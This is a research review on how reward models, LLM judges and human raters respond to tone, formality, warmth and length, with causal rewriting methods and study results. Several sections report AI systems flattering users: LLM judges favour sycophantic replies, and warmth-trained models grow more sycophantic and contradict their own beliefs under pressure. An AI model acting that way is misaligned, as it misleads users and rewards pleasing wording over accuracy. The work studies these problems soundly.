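Findeis and colleagues suggest that the LLM judge and the non-experts may follow simpler rules than the experts, which the measured traits capture more easily. Random errors in the human labels could also contribute, but they would weaken all the associations by about the same proportion. GPT-4-Turbo's strength for verbosity is 0.38, almost the same as the non-experts' 0.37, while its strength for formality is about a third higher than theirs. This suggests that GPT-4-Turbo also leans more towards formal language, or towards something that accompanies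 it.

Wedgwood and colleagues report a sharper difference in advice about academic life. They took pairs of Reddit comments whose upvotes showed which one users preferred, and asked GPT-5.1 to choose between them. GPT-5.1 favoured longer and more formal comments, while the users tended to favour concise and informal ones. A chatbot trained on GPT-5.1's choices instead of human ratings might become more formal than the forum's users would like.

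Across the academic and legal advice forums, GPT-5.1 agreed with Reddit users only about 30% of the time, below the 50% expected from random picks. On Community Alignment, LMArena and PRISM combined, it agreed with people 70% of the time. The low Reddit figure could reflect a real conflict in taste, but it could also come from accidentally reversed Reddit labels, which would turn 70% agreement into 30%. Movva and colleagues' separate finding that Reddit users favour informal language makes a real difference more plausible. Reading a few dozen of the pairs alongside their upvotes would be a quick check.

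The differences are smaller on the three combined datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview all favoured responses about emotions and empathy more than people did, and responses about personal growth and resilience less. The gap was at least 7 points for each model. Claude was the only judge that disfavoured responses expressing a personal stance or identity without AI disclaimers. LLM judges can thus favour different personas, though their overall choices still agree more with each other's (about 82%) than with people's (about 70%).

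### Why the direction changes between datasets

Informality helps a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurts it on PRISM, and differences in how the feature was described cannot fully explain this. The reversal remained when Movva and colleagues used the same annotator and description for all the datasets. On PRISM, the preference against an informal, expressive tone was the largest effect among the 12 features they compared this way.

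The raters may have different tastes, but the same raters could also produce opposite results if they judged different prompts. Suppose formal replies win 60% of the time on serious prompts and 40% on playful ones. If 80% of the prompts in a dataset are serious, formal replies win 56% overall. If 20% are serious, they win 44%. The win-rate change moves from +12 points to −12, even though the raters' preferences are the same.

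The prompts in these datasets do differ in this way. PRISM's conversations concern contentious subjects, where a joke could seem careless. LMArena's visitors write whatever they like, including requests for fiction and role-play. An analyst can test this explanation by letting the effect of formality vary with the type of prompt:

P(A wins) = σ(α + β₁z + β₂(z × s) + γℓ)

Here s is 1 for serious prompts and 0 for playful ones, so β₁ is the effect on playful prompts and β₁ + β₂ is the effect on serious ones. If z is +1 when response A is more formal and −1 when it is less formal, the example gives β₁ = −0.41 and β₂ = +0.81.

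The association may also depend on who or what wrote the responses. On Reddit, people wrote both comments, and an informal one may come from a regular who knows the forum and its subject. In PRISM, an informal reply may come from one of the weaker models. Informality could therefore accompany good answers on Reddit and poor ones in PRISM. Adding each model's identity to the regression would help test this for PRISM, but the Reddit comments have no equivalent label.

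Keeping only clear-cut choices from PRISM and Reddit makes a weak preference about tone look stronger. To compare the strength of tone preferences across datasets, a researcher would need to apply similar selection rules to each.

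## Testing whether the feature causes the preference

Even with length held constant, a regression coefficient for formality may reflect something that accompanies formality, such as better spelling. An analyst can control for spelling by adding a count of typos to the regression, but can't control for other differences between formal and casual responses without thinking of them first.

To test for a cause, an analyst compares two versions of the same reply. For a prompt x, let y(1) be a formal version of a reply and y(0) a casual version that is identical in every other respect. If R is the score, the average treatment effect (ATE) of formality is

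ATE = average of [R(x, y(1)) − R(x, y(0))]

The score can come from a reward model or from people. Ordinary datasets almost never contain both versions, so someone has to write the missing one. The two rice replies are one such pair, written by hand. For thousands of pairs, researchers have a language model do the rewriting, and its mistakes become the main problem.

### Rewriting the rewrite

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4o to change only one attribute of a response, but GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos as well. If it turned a casual, badly spelled reply into a formal one, the change in score would mix the effects of formality and spelling.

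Their remedy is to have GPT-4o make the casual reply formal, then make that formal version casual again. The analyst compares the scores of the two rewrites and leaves out the original. Both rewrites have GPT-4o's spelling, so spelling doesn't affect the comparison.

The researchers tested this on film reviews with an attribute that should have no effect, namely whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. An open reward model called FsfairX gave two of the reviews these scores:

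| Review | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| B: starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

There are three ways to estimate the effect of starting with a vowel:

- Comparing the originals gives −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4.
- Comparing each original with its rewrite gives −2.0 for A and 0 for B, an average of −1.0.
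- Comparing the two rewrites gives 0 for A and −0.1 for B, an average of −0.05.

Only the last estimate is close to the truth. Across all the reviews, the first two estimates moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. If the feature had been a casual tone instead of starting with a vowel, an analyst using either of the simpler methods would have wrongly concluded that the reward model penalises casual writing.

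Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The rewriter's unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add the same amount to the score whether or not the response has the attribute. Rewrites that change formality could easily violate both. A formal rewrite tends to be longer and a casual one shorter, so the change in length depends on the direction and doesn't cancel out. A typo may lower the score more in a formal letter than in a casual message, which would violate the second assumption.

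Two of their examples, in which GPT-4o changed the sentiment of replies from HH-RLHF, show which errors cancel. In one, the original reply asked what the user meant by "task rabbit". The positive rewrite explained the service instead, and GPT-4o kept that explanation when it rewrote the positive version to be negative. The first rewrite raised ArmoRM's score by 0.031, but the two rewrites' scores differ by only 0.014 because both contain the explanation.

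In the other, a reply listed what a degree in criminal justice enables a graduate to do. The negative rewrite changed "able to" to "unable to", and the second rewrite changed it back. The original scored 0.107, the negative rewrite 0.039 and the second rewrite 0.109. Under double rewriting, the whole gap of 0.070 between the two rewrites would count as an effect of sentiment, although the negative version also makes a different claim.

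On real reward models, comparing original responses gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than double rewriting did. The researchers suggest that the well-known bias of reward models towards length may come mainly from the data used to measure it. The simple comparison understated the effect of sentiment, the closest of the four attributes to tone.

The effect can also depend on which replies an analyst starts with. Making formal replies casual may lower the score by more than making casual replies formal raises it. A developer who is considering making a formal chat model more casual needs the first figure. Reber and colleagues found that the two effects can differ substantially, so an analyst should report each one as well as their average.

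### Jargon and vagueness, for reward models and for people

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewriting in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* to compare the preferences of reward models with those of people. They made 100 pairs for each of five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference data, scored the pairs. For every feature except vagueness, the researchers also collected three judgements per pair from paid participants in the US and UK and took the majority.

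Jargon is the feature closest to formality. The rewriter added technical terms for an expert audience, then replaced them with everyday words for the comparison version. In the paper's example, a plain remark about exercise and blood pressure becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". The reward models chose the jargon version in 47.5% of pairs, while people chose it in 20.9% (19 of the 91 pairs with a clear majority).

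The reward models' error was therefore that they were close to indifferent to jargon, while people disliked it. Their choices in individual pairs were no better than chance. They disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the jargon pairs, while two raters picking at random with the same frequencies would disagree in about 49%.

People rejected jargon in about four out of five controlled pairs. But in a sample of 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, when only one response contained jargon, raters chose that response 54.4% of the time. Such an association can mislead because jargon in ordinary responses may accompany expertise, and rewriting separates jargon from expertise. Part of the gap could also arise because different raters labeled the training data and the rewritten responses probably use jargon more heavily than most real responses that contain it.

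To test vagueness, the rewriter replaced specific claims with broad statements that touched on many aspects of the question. The reward models chose the vague version about 61% of the time, far more often than people did, and again disagreed with the human majority in over half of the pairs. Most of the questions were about language processing research, so three of the researchers, who had the expertise to judge the answers, supplied the human judgements themselves. They also knew what the experiment was about.

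Formatting may account for some of the vagueness result. In the paper's printed example, the specific answer is in paragraphs, while the vague one is a series of short labelled points. The same reward models scored the more structured version higher in 89.5% of the pairs that tested structure. A cleaner test would give both answers the same layout.

The sycophancy pairs are relevant to warmth because the rewriter made each reply validate the user's view and mirror their language. People chose the agreeable version about half the time, while three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) chose it about 75–85% of the time. A developer who relied on those judges would have wrongly concluded that people prefer a more agreeable assistant.

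### Receptive rewrites and human raters

*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on how a reply delivers bad news. Conversational receptiveness is language that shows a willingness to engage with another person's view, even when disagreeing with it. Examples include acknowledging the view, hedging claims and pointing out common ground.

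The researchers took 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each post came with a reply saying the poster was in the wrong. People had written 50 of the replies, and language models had written the other 50. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, rewrote the human replies to be more receptive without changing the verdict, and each model did the same with its own replies.

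Each of the 200 participants saw five posts. For each one, they gave their opinion of the poster's conduct, then saw the original reply and the rewrite side by side in random order. They rated the quality of each reply on a seven-point scale. They also said which reply the poster would be more likely to listen to and which writer they would rather ask for advice, both on a scale from −2 (definitely the original) to +2 (definitely the rewrite). The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

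| Outcome | Human-written originals | Model-written originals |
|---|---|---|
| Change in quality rating | +1.50 (1.33 to 1.67) | +0.13 (0.02 to 0.24) |
| More likely to be heeded | +1.00 (0.90 to 1.09) | +0.24 (0.14 to 0.34) |
| Preferred for advice | +0.99 (0.89 to 1.08) | +0.20 (0.09 to 0.30) |

Length explains almost none of this. The rewrites of human replies were 6.5 words longer on average, and those of model replies were 0.6 words shorter. At equal length, the estimated effect of rewriting on quality is 1.51 for human replies and 0.14 for model replies. Sympathy with the poster doesn't explain the large effect either. Among participants who thought the poster was in the wrong, rewriting raised the quality rating by 1.66 points for human replies and by 0.12 for model replies, where the interval includes zero.

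The difference between human and model originals is harder to interpret. The rewrites raised measured receptiveness by similar amounts (2.7 standard deviations for human replies and 2.2 for model replies), but their effect on quality was more than ten times larger for human replies. Isley and colleagues note that the models' originals were already 1.4 standard deviations more receptive, and that the preference for a rewrite shrank as the original became more receptive. When the question was which reply the poster would heed, the preference shrank by 0.35 points per standard deviation. At that rate, the difference in the originals' receptiveness would account for about 0.49 of the 0.76-point gap between the two groups. This estimate is generous because the researchers fitted the slope to both groups together, so the gap itself contributed to the slope.

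The rewriter's style could account for some of the rest. When GPT-5.6 Terra rewrote a Reddit comment, it probably made the comment more fluent as well as more receptive, as the researchers acknowledge. They used single rewrites, which don't cancel out the gain in fluency. When a model rewrote its own reply, fluency should have changed much less because the same model wrote both versions. The +0.13 is therefore the better guide to what a developer would gain by making a modern chat model more receptive.

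The human result may also reflect reduced hostility more than added warmth. The researchers' measure of receptiveness gives hostility and contempt about twice the weight of any other aspect, and Reddit comments can be harsh. One in the wider dataset ends with "Grow up and be a damn parent." The experiment shows that people prefer the gentler version of such comments, but not which changes they liked. Testing a version that only removes the insults would help to separate the effect of reduced hostility from that of added warmth.

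### Testing proposed reasons one by one

The experiments so far begin with a feature that a researcher has chosen. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, instead train a language model to read a pair of responses and propose reasons why a reward model scored one higher. A reason might be that the better response uses friendlier language. They then test the reason in both directions:

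1. Add the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and check that its score rises.
2. Remove it from the higher-scoring response and check that its score falls.

A reason passes if both score changes have the expected sign. Testing both directions gives some protection against the rewriter's habits. If every edit by the rewriter happened to raise the score, the check for an increase would become easier to pass and the check for a decrease harder.

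The researchers trained the explainer further on the reasons that passed. Afterwards, across three reward models, an LLM judge given a single reason could pick the higher-scoring response 82–92% of the time, but only 38–48% of the reasons passed both that check and the causal test.

A true reason can fail this test because the rewrite was poor, and a false one can pass because a change of any size counts. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, a quarter of all reasons would pass by chance. Requiring a minimum change in score would make a pass more informative.

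To look for biases, He and colleagues examined 50 response pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. In cases where the reward model disagreed with people, they kept the reasons that passed both checks, then had GPT-5.5 filter them and group them into six patterns. One is "polished prestige style", meaning formal, refined or technical wording that makes similar content seem more expert. In their example, "You can expect around 70% accuracy" becomes "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%." Another is assertive wording, such as "should expect" instead of "can expect".

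This is direct but limited evidence that a reward model can favour formal wording for its own sake. The researchers report no effect size for polished style, and the pattern combines formality with technical vocabulary, which Bharadwaj and colleagues found people dislike.

One of their printed cases comes closer to testing casual tone. Two replies explain what happens when you mix red and blue, and the lower-scoring one is full of phrases like "you know" and "Kind of interesting how that works, right?" Replacing this filler with direct wording raised its FsfairX score by 0.48. Replacing direct wording with filler in the higher-scoring reply lowered its score by 1.20, slightly more than the original gap of 1.14 between the replies. However, the filler also makes a reply longer, and the researchers chose this single pair as an example.

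### How rewrites fail, and how to check them

An analyst should inspect the rewrites before trusting any estimate based on them. The table gives the main ways they fail.

| Failure | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The content changes | "Able to" becomes "unable to" | Compare the claims and the conclusion in both versions, and drop pairs that differ |
| The length changes | A casual version loses a sentence | Report the difference in words, and estimate the effect at equal length |
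| The text becomes unnatural | A question about folding clothes so that they're "annoyingly the same size" | Have people read a sample, and drop replies for which the attribute makes no sense |
| The rewriter's own style comes in | Typos disappear | Compare the scores of the originals with those of the double rewrites, which should match |
| The feature barely changes | A "formal" version keeps its slang | Measure the feature in both versions, with people checking a sample |

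A content check can be useful even if it is narrow. Isley and colleagues had an LLM compare only the verdicts, and it found that 97.9% of their full set of rewritten human comments kept the original verdict. They then screened the 100 experimental items by hand. For the rice replies, the equivalent would be to confirm that both give the same storage time, cooling time and reheating advice.

Rewriting a finished reply also preserves its content better than asking for a new one in a different tone. When Isley and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash to answer more receptively, the models became more likely to side with the user. When the models wrote an ordinary reply first and then revised its manner, their judgements hardly changed. If an experiment generates its formal and casual replies separately, they could therefore differ in advice as well as tone without the researchers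 noticing.

A rewriter forced to keep the word count the same may pad the casual version or cut facts from the formal one, so that the two differ in content instead of length. It is usually better to let the length vary a little and adjust for it afterwards, as Isley and colleagues did.

Smaller edits leave less room for error. He and colleagues first have a model find the few short phrases that show the behaviour, and then edit around those. LLM judges rated how well edits removed a behaviour and left the rest alone, giving this method 9.2–9.3 on a ten-point scale and a plain instruction 8.0–8.4. The method suits a feature such as hedging, which appears in particular words. Formality runs through a whole reply, so editing only a few phrases could leave a jarring mix of registers.

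An LLM can rate an edit highly even when it changes more than the target feature. In one example from He and colleagues, the edit adds the target, a question asking which type of wave the user means, but also deletes an irrelevant question about whether the moon has water waves. The score rises by 2.5, and some of that increase could come from the deletion. People would probably catch the deletion if they compared the two versions without knowing the target and listed every difference.

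### How much of this concerns formality and persona

None of these four works varies formality alone and records which version people choose. The closest causal results for people are that they dislike jargon and prefer receptive replies. But a reply can be formal without jargon, as the formal rice reply is. Receptiveness is an aspect of tone, but Isley and colleagues tested it only on criticism of someone's conduct.

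The evidence on formality in reward models consists of the polished style that He and colleagues found in RM-Mistral-7B and Nadaf's steering results for Skywork and ArmoRM. Both suggest a preference for formal language, but neither clearly isolates formality or shows that people share the preference.

None of the four works tests persona itself. To test the persona "a blunt expert", an analyst could have a rewriter produce four versions of each reply: blunt or friendly, each with or without expert vocabulary. Suppose bluntness alone lowers the average score by 0.2, expert vocabulary alone lowers it by 0.1, and the two together raise it by 0.3. The combined effect is then 0.6 higher than the sum of the separate effects, so the persona affects the score beyond what its features contribute separately.

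Testing formality with human judges would need more pairs than the studies above used. In PRISM, people preferred the more formal reply about 54.5% of the time. If the causal effect were that large, an experiment with one independent judgement per pair would need about 970 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting it. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, which is small enough to detect the reaction to jargon but too large to detect an effect of this size.

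## Telling rater taste from quality

Even if a large experiment showed that formality alone makes people prefer a reply, a developer would still have to decide whether a model should learn from that preference. The preference could reflect a mistake in judgment, a real difference in quality, or a taste that other readers don't share.

### Three views of a reward for tone

One view is that higher scores for tone are a bias to remove. Developers collect ratings to learn which response helps more, and a preference between the two rice replies can't show that. Raters often can't check a response's content, so they may judge it by how it sounds, and a model can learn to sound better without becoming more accurate.

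Another view is that an appropriate tone is part of a good response. A reply is useful only if the reader understands it and acts on it, and tone can affect both. In the experiment with receptive rewrites, participants thought people would be more likely to heed criticism when it was worded more gently, even though the verdict was the same.

Focusing only on accuracy can also make responses worse. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 390 scenarios that invite sycophancy and 110 that test whether a model gives deserved validation. A system prompt telling the models to prioritise accuracy made all of them less sycophantic. It also led to more failures to give deserved validation, and about half of the new failures were severe.

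A third view is that the value of a tone depends on the task and the reader. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) assign a direct tone to maths and legal questions, a professional one to medical questions and a warm one to emotional support. The casual rice reply may be better for someone cooking dinner, and the formal one for a notice in a restaurant kitchen. If so, an average preference over all prompts and readers is a poor guide to which reply is better in either case.

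Part of this disagreement is about values, but part of it is testable. Wording that makes a reply easier to follow helps the reader. But if the wording only makes the reply seem more accurate, it gives the reader a false belief, which should count against the reply on any of these views. The table applies five tests to the rice replies.

| Test | With the rice replies | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
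| Does the preference survive when correctness is equal? | Compare the replies as they are, since their advice is identical | If raters are indifferent, formality may win elsewhere only because it accompanies better answers |
| Do raters who know the subject share it? | Ask food safety specialists | If only lay raters favour the formal reply, they may be treating formality as a sign of expertise |
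| Does it hold across raters? | Have many people judge many similar pairs | If people consistently differ, no single register will suit everyone |
| Would raters endorse it on reflection? | Show raters how often they chose the formal reply, and ask whether a chatbot should learn from that | If they say no, the developer has less reason to train on their choices |
| Does it hide errors? | Put a wrong cooling time in one reply | If raters miss the error more often in formal wording, the preference is harmful |

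The experiments with jargon and receptive rewrites show that how something is written can affect people's judgments of it even when the content stays much the same, though neither isolated the effect of formality.

MultiPref's experts favoured formal language nearly as much as its non-experts did, so ignorance of the subject doesn't seem to explain most of the association between formality and preference. But the formal responses may also have had better content, which experts are well placed to notice. Giving experts pairs of responses with identical facts would be a stronger test, although they might still favour formal wording because it is standard in their profession.

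### What PRISM participants rewarded

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares what people say they value with what they rate highly. It analyses 29,347 responses that 1,396 PRISM participants rated from 1 to 100. Before any conversation, the participants had said how important seven attributes were to them, including factuality, helpfulness and creativity.

The researchers measured 12 features of each response's text and fitted this regression:

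rating = c + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₁₂x₁₂ + m + p

Here the x values are the features, c is a constant for each conversation, m adjusts for the model that wrote the response, and p adjusts for the response's position on the screen. The constant accounts for whatever the responses in a conversation share, so the regression compares answers that the same person received to the same prompt. For eight of the features, the table gives the change in rating for a one-standard-deviation increase in that feature.

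| Feature | Change in rating (points) |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Positive sentiment | +0.19 |
| Validation phrases | +0.09 |
| Caution phrases | +0.05 |
| Refusals or AI disclaimers | −2.14 |

Length has the largest effect. One standard deviation of length adds about a tenth of the gap between the highest and lowest ratings in a typical conversation, which was 52 points. In later turns, where participants compared two responses from the same model, length still added 1.84 points.

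The two features closest to warmth, positive sentiment and validation phrases such as "great question" and "thank you for sharing", had almost no association with ratings. This seems to conflict with Findeis and colleagues' result that the friendlier response wins 62% of relevant pairs in PRISM. Their figure doesn't control for length or model, so some of the apparent preference for friendliness may come from longer answers by better models. The text measures are also crude. A reply can be warm without stock phrases, and the sentiment score, which is computed automatically from the words in a response, can rise because the reply describes a pleasant subject, such as a beach.

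After each conversation, participants also rated their preferred first response on the seven attributes. They rated longer responses as more factual and informative. The standardised association was 0.09 for a response's length relative to its rivals and 0.16 for its own length. It was only 0.01 for the density of numbers and capitalised words such as names, which the researchers had chosen as a text measure of factuality.

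This perception may be partly accurate, because longer answers often contain more information and the survey asked about "factual and informative" as a single attribute. Nobody checked the facts in the responses, so we can't tell from this result how much of the perception was wrong.

### Stated and revealed preferences

Participants gave factuality an average importance of 88.7 out of 100 and helpfulness 89.6. The survey didn't ask about length, layout or tone.

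For each of the seven attributes, Chen and colleagues chose a text proxy, a computable feature meant to represent the attribute. If people act on their priorities, those who care more about factuality, for example, should give more credit for its proxy. But when an attribute's importance rose by one standard deviation relative to a person's other priorities, the credit for its proxy rose by an average of only 0.09 points, and the 95% interval (−0.08 to 0.25) included zero.

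The result changed when the researchers instead averaged how factual, creative or safe other participants had found each model's responses. People who cared more about an attribute gave higher ratings to models that others perceived as strong on it. In a single regression with the different measures, the average coefficient was 0.85 for perceived attributes and 0.00 for text proxies. The effect disappeared when the researchers matched each priority with perceptions of a different attribute, so a general liking for good models doesn't explain it.

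Raters' stated priorities are therefore related to their ratings, but some measures can miss the relationship. The researchers added this comparison after planning the study, and an average of many people's perceptions is less noisy than one feature of one text. Still, the finding is a warning for studies of formality, because a rater who asks for "professional" answers may not mean long words or no contractions.

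Requests about a concrete feature were more informative about how much weight participants gave that feature. Some participants asked in their feedback for shorter or longer answers. Those whose requests in other conversations leaned more toward shorter answers gave length less weight, by 0.78 points per standard deviation in the balance of requests. The link remained when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations, and it appeared even though their automatic coding caught only about a fifth of requests about length.

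None of this shows whether people would endorse their tendency to rate responses higher for length or tone. They stated their priorities before seeing any responses, and nobody showed them the pattern in their ratings. Suppose a rater chose the formal reply in 31 of 50 pairs like the rice replies. Asking the rater why might produce only a plausible story, because people can even explain choices they did not make, as Chen and colleagues note. It would be better to ask the rater whether a chatbot should write more formally because of those 31 choices.

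### How much raters differ

Movva and colleagues estimated how far raters in Community Alignment vary by giving each rater a separate coefficient for a feature:

βₐ ~ Normal(β, τ²)

Here βₐ is the coefficient for rater a, β is the average, and τ is the spread between raters. For prose instead of lists, the average is −0.37 and the spread is 0.42. Zero is therefore 0.88 standard deviations above the average, so under a normal distribution about 19% of raters would prefer prose. This is close to the researchers' estimate of 18%, even though lists are strongly preferred overall. If the spread were 0.22, only about 5% would prefer prose.

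The next largest spread in the dataset, 0.22, is for a feature that distinguishes prose from outlines or templates in responses to requests for drafted text. The two most divisive features are therefore both about layout. Community Alignment's responses rarely differ in tone, so the dataset can't show whether tone is equally divisive.

Chen and colleagues fitted a similar model to the PRISM data, using ratings adjusted for how widely each person's scores varied. The average weight on length was 0.23, and the spread between people was 0.17. If the weights follow a normal curve, about 9% of participants prefer shorter answers, other things being equal. The estimated spread was zero for validation phrases and too small to distinguish from zero for positive sentiment. The weak average results for these features therefore don't seem to come from people who enjoy praise and people who dislike it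 cancelling each other out. However, participants had a median of six conversations each, so modest differences between them could have gone undetected.

The weight a person gave to length also varied between conversations, as much as the average weight varied between people. Participants gave length more weight when their prompts were long, and 1.68 points more weight in conversations about controversial topics than in unguided ones. This supports the view that a feature's value depends on the task, at least for length.

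Each participant's tastes were also hard to identify. When the researchers estimated each participant's weights from two random halves of their conversations, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. Such unreliable estimates limit how well a developer can personalise responses from a short history.

Agreement among raters wouldn't establish quality either, because a whole group can make the same mistake, such as taking length for accuracy.

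### When manner hides errors

Chen and colleagues summarise *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) as finding that people judge assertive responses to be more factual than they are.

Later work is consistent with this but less direct. The PRISM results link length to perceived factuality, but the study did not check the facts. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on HH-RLHF's votes against uncertain answers may learn to avoid expressing any uncertainty, instead of the more useful lesson of giving a helpful answer where possible.

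For formality, an analyst could change the cooling time in one of the rice replies from one hour to ten hours. Suppose formality adds 0.5 to a reply's score and a correct cooling time adds 2. A casual reply with the error would then beat a correct casual reply 12% of the time, and a formal reply with the error would beat it 18% of the time. The formal reply wins more often even though raters notice the error equally well in both registers.

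Suppose formal wording also makes the error harder to notice, so that the error lowers the formal reply's score by only 1 point. The wrong reply then wins 38% of the time. The analyst can't tell from raters' choices alone which process is at work in a single pair, so the analyst should also ask raters to mark any statement they believe is false.

### Models trained to be warmer

Making a model warmer may also cause it to make more errors. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite the responses in 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT, asking for warmer wording with the same meaning and factual content. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewrites. They compared each warm model with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common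 falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

| Question | Increase in error rate after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| No added context | 7.4 |
| User expresses an emotion | 8.9 |
| User expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| User states a false belief | 11.0 |
| User states a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task. On questions without added context, the average increase ranged from 4.9 points for general knowledge to 8.6 for medicine. (The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which is well above these averages.)

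Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations:

- **General damage to the model.** Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.
- **Weaker safeguards.** Warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates.
- **Length.** Warm responses were shorter, but warmth training still added 6.99 points to the error rate at equal length.
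- **Fine-tuning itself.** The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Error rates changed by between +3 and −13 points, and were significantly lower than the warm models' in 79% of conditions.

Telling models to be warm in the system prompt also raised error rates, though less consistently. The warm rewrites combined informal language, empathy and validation, so it's unclear from the experiment which of these caused the errors.

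Shi and colleagues dispute that warmth is the main cause. They rebuilt the training data on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and added a control group trained on the original responses. A further version fitted the tone to the type of question. Averaging their results over the three tests that both teams used (general knowledge, common falsehoods and medicine) gives these losses in accuracy:

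| Model | Original responses | Warm rewrites | Tone fitted to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.3 points | 6.0 points | 3.7 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7 points | 6.3 points | 5.7 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.0 points | 5.3 points | 8.0 points |
| Average | 6.3 points | 5.9 points | 5.8 points |

Training on the original responses did about as much damage as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the damage to a mismatch between the long conversations in training and the short factual questions in the tests. Warm rewriting added slightly to the damage for Llama and Qwen but reduced it for DeepSeek.

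The two sets of results may be compatible. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control only on larger models, and used about a tenth as many conversations. General damage from fine-tuning could therefore explain more of the loss in small models than in large ones. The cold style may also have helped with factual questions by making answers more direct, which would exaggerate the harm from warmth. But the new control used the original responses without rewriting them, so they may differ from the warm ones in more than tone. Rewriting them in a neutral style would give a fairer comparison.

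Another experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that warmth does make models less honest under pressure. They trained models on 4,803 examples closer to the test questions, either with warm answers throughout or with the tone fitted to the task. On common falsehoods, the warm models did as well as the others or slightly better. On MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, all three warm models scored below their originals and 7 to 29 points below the versions with a fitted tone. This agrees with Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that warmth does more harm when users state false beliefs.

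The effect of a warm system prompt also depended on the task and the model. The prompt from the earlier study lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on general knowledge from 73% to 62%. A prompt that asked for warmth only in response to emotional content gave that model its best score. The earlier study's prompt raised Llama's accuracy in mathematics from 39% to 65% but lowered it in medical reasoning from 43% to 22%.

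Raters who compare single replies may see few of these problems. In *FIGS*, 94% of the sycophantic failures came after a model's first reply. Raters who see only first replies could therefore reward a pleasant tone without knowing what the model later agrees to.

### Letting readers choose the register

If the best register depends on the reader, a chatbot has to find out what each reader wants. One approach is to mirror how the user writes. *LikeBench* (Rahman, Sun and colleagues, 2025) scores this as "formality matching", which covers register, emojis and slang. A language model plays 50 users, each with a detailed personality and conversation style, and rates the chatbot on this and six other measures. Each simulated user holds ten five-turn sessions with the chatbot, which has to learn the user's preferences from the conversation.

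Because the users are simulated, a high score shows only that another model judged the chatbot to suit a written profile. Real people may not want a chatbot to mirror them. For example, someone who types in slang may still want a formal answer about a medicine.

To settle this, a developer could show each live user the same answer in both registers, let them set a default, and see whether they keep it for different tasks. Judging by the PRISM results on length, a choice between two concrete versions would probably show what users prefer better than a general request for "professional" replies. The developer would also need to compare how often users catch mistakes in each register, since people may choose a style that makes errors harder to see.

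## Whether training on preferences shifts a model's style

If raters favour formal replies, training on their choices could make a model write more formally. Style drift is a change in a model's tone, formality, formatting or persona during training. Chat models clearly write differently from the base models they start as, which have only learned to predict text. This difference doesn't show that raters' preferences changed the style, because developers change several things along the way.

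### What would show preference-driven drift

After pretraining, a typical chat model goes through several stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate example answers. Preference tuning follows, often with DPO, and some developers then add reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Any of these stages can change the model's style. An analyst therefore needs the checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from just before and just after the preference stage. A full test has five steps:

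1. Have both checkpoints answer the same new prompts several times, with the same system prompt and settings.
2. Measure the same features in both sets of answers, with the same annotator.
3. Estimate how strongly each feature predicts the chosen response in the pairs used for training.
4. Check that the features raters reward have grown, the ones they penalise have shrunk, and the ones they ignore have stayed about the same.
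5. Repeat the training from the same starting checkpoint with the preference for one feature removed, and check that the drift in that feature disappears.

The first four steps might produce these made-up results:

| Feature | Win-rate change in the training pairs | Share of responses before | Share of responses after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists and headings | +15 points | 30% | 52% |
| Formal language | +9 points | 40% | 55% |
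| Jokes | −6 points | 8% | 3% |
| Addresses the reader as "you" | 0 | 60% | 61% |
| Emojis | 0 | 5% | 20% |

The model's use of lists, formal language and jokes changed in the direction that raters' choices predict, while its use of "you" hardly changed. Its use of emojis quadrupled even though raters were indifferent to them. Emojis may accompany something that raters reward, such as friendliness, or the increase may have nothing to do with the labels.

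For the fifth step, suppose the formal reply won 5,450 of the 10,000 pairs that differ in formality. Deleting 900 of those wins at random leaves formal and informal replies with 4,550 wins each. If a model trained on the remaining pairs still becomes more formal, a preference for formality is not the main cause. Training a control model after deleting 900 pairs regardless of which reply won would show whether the loss of data matters. Projecting responses onto a persona vector can help predict a shift, but testing the cause requires retraining.

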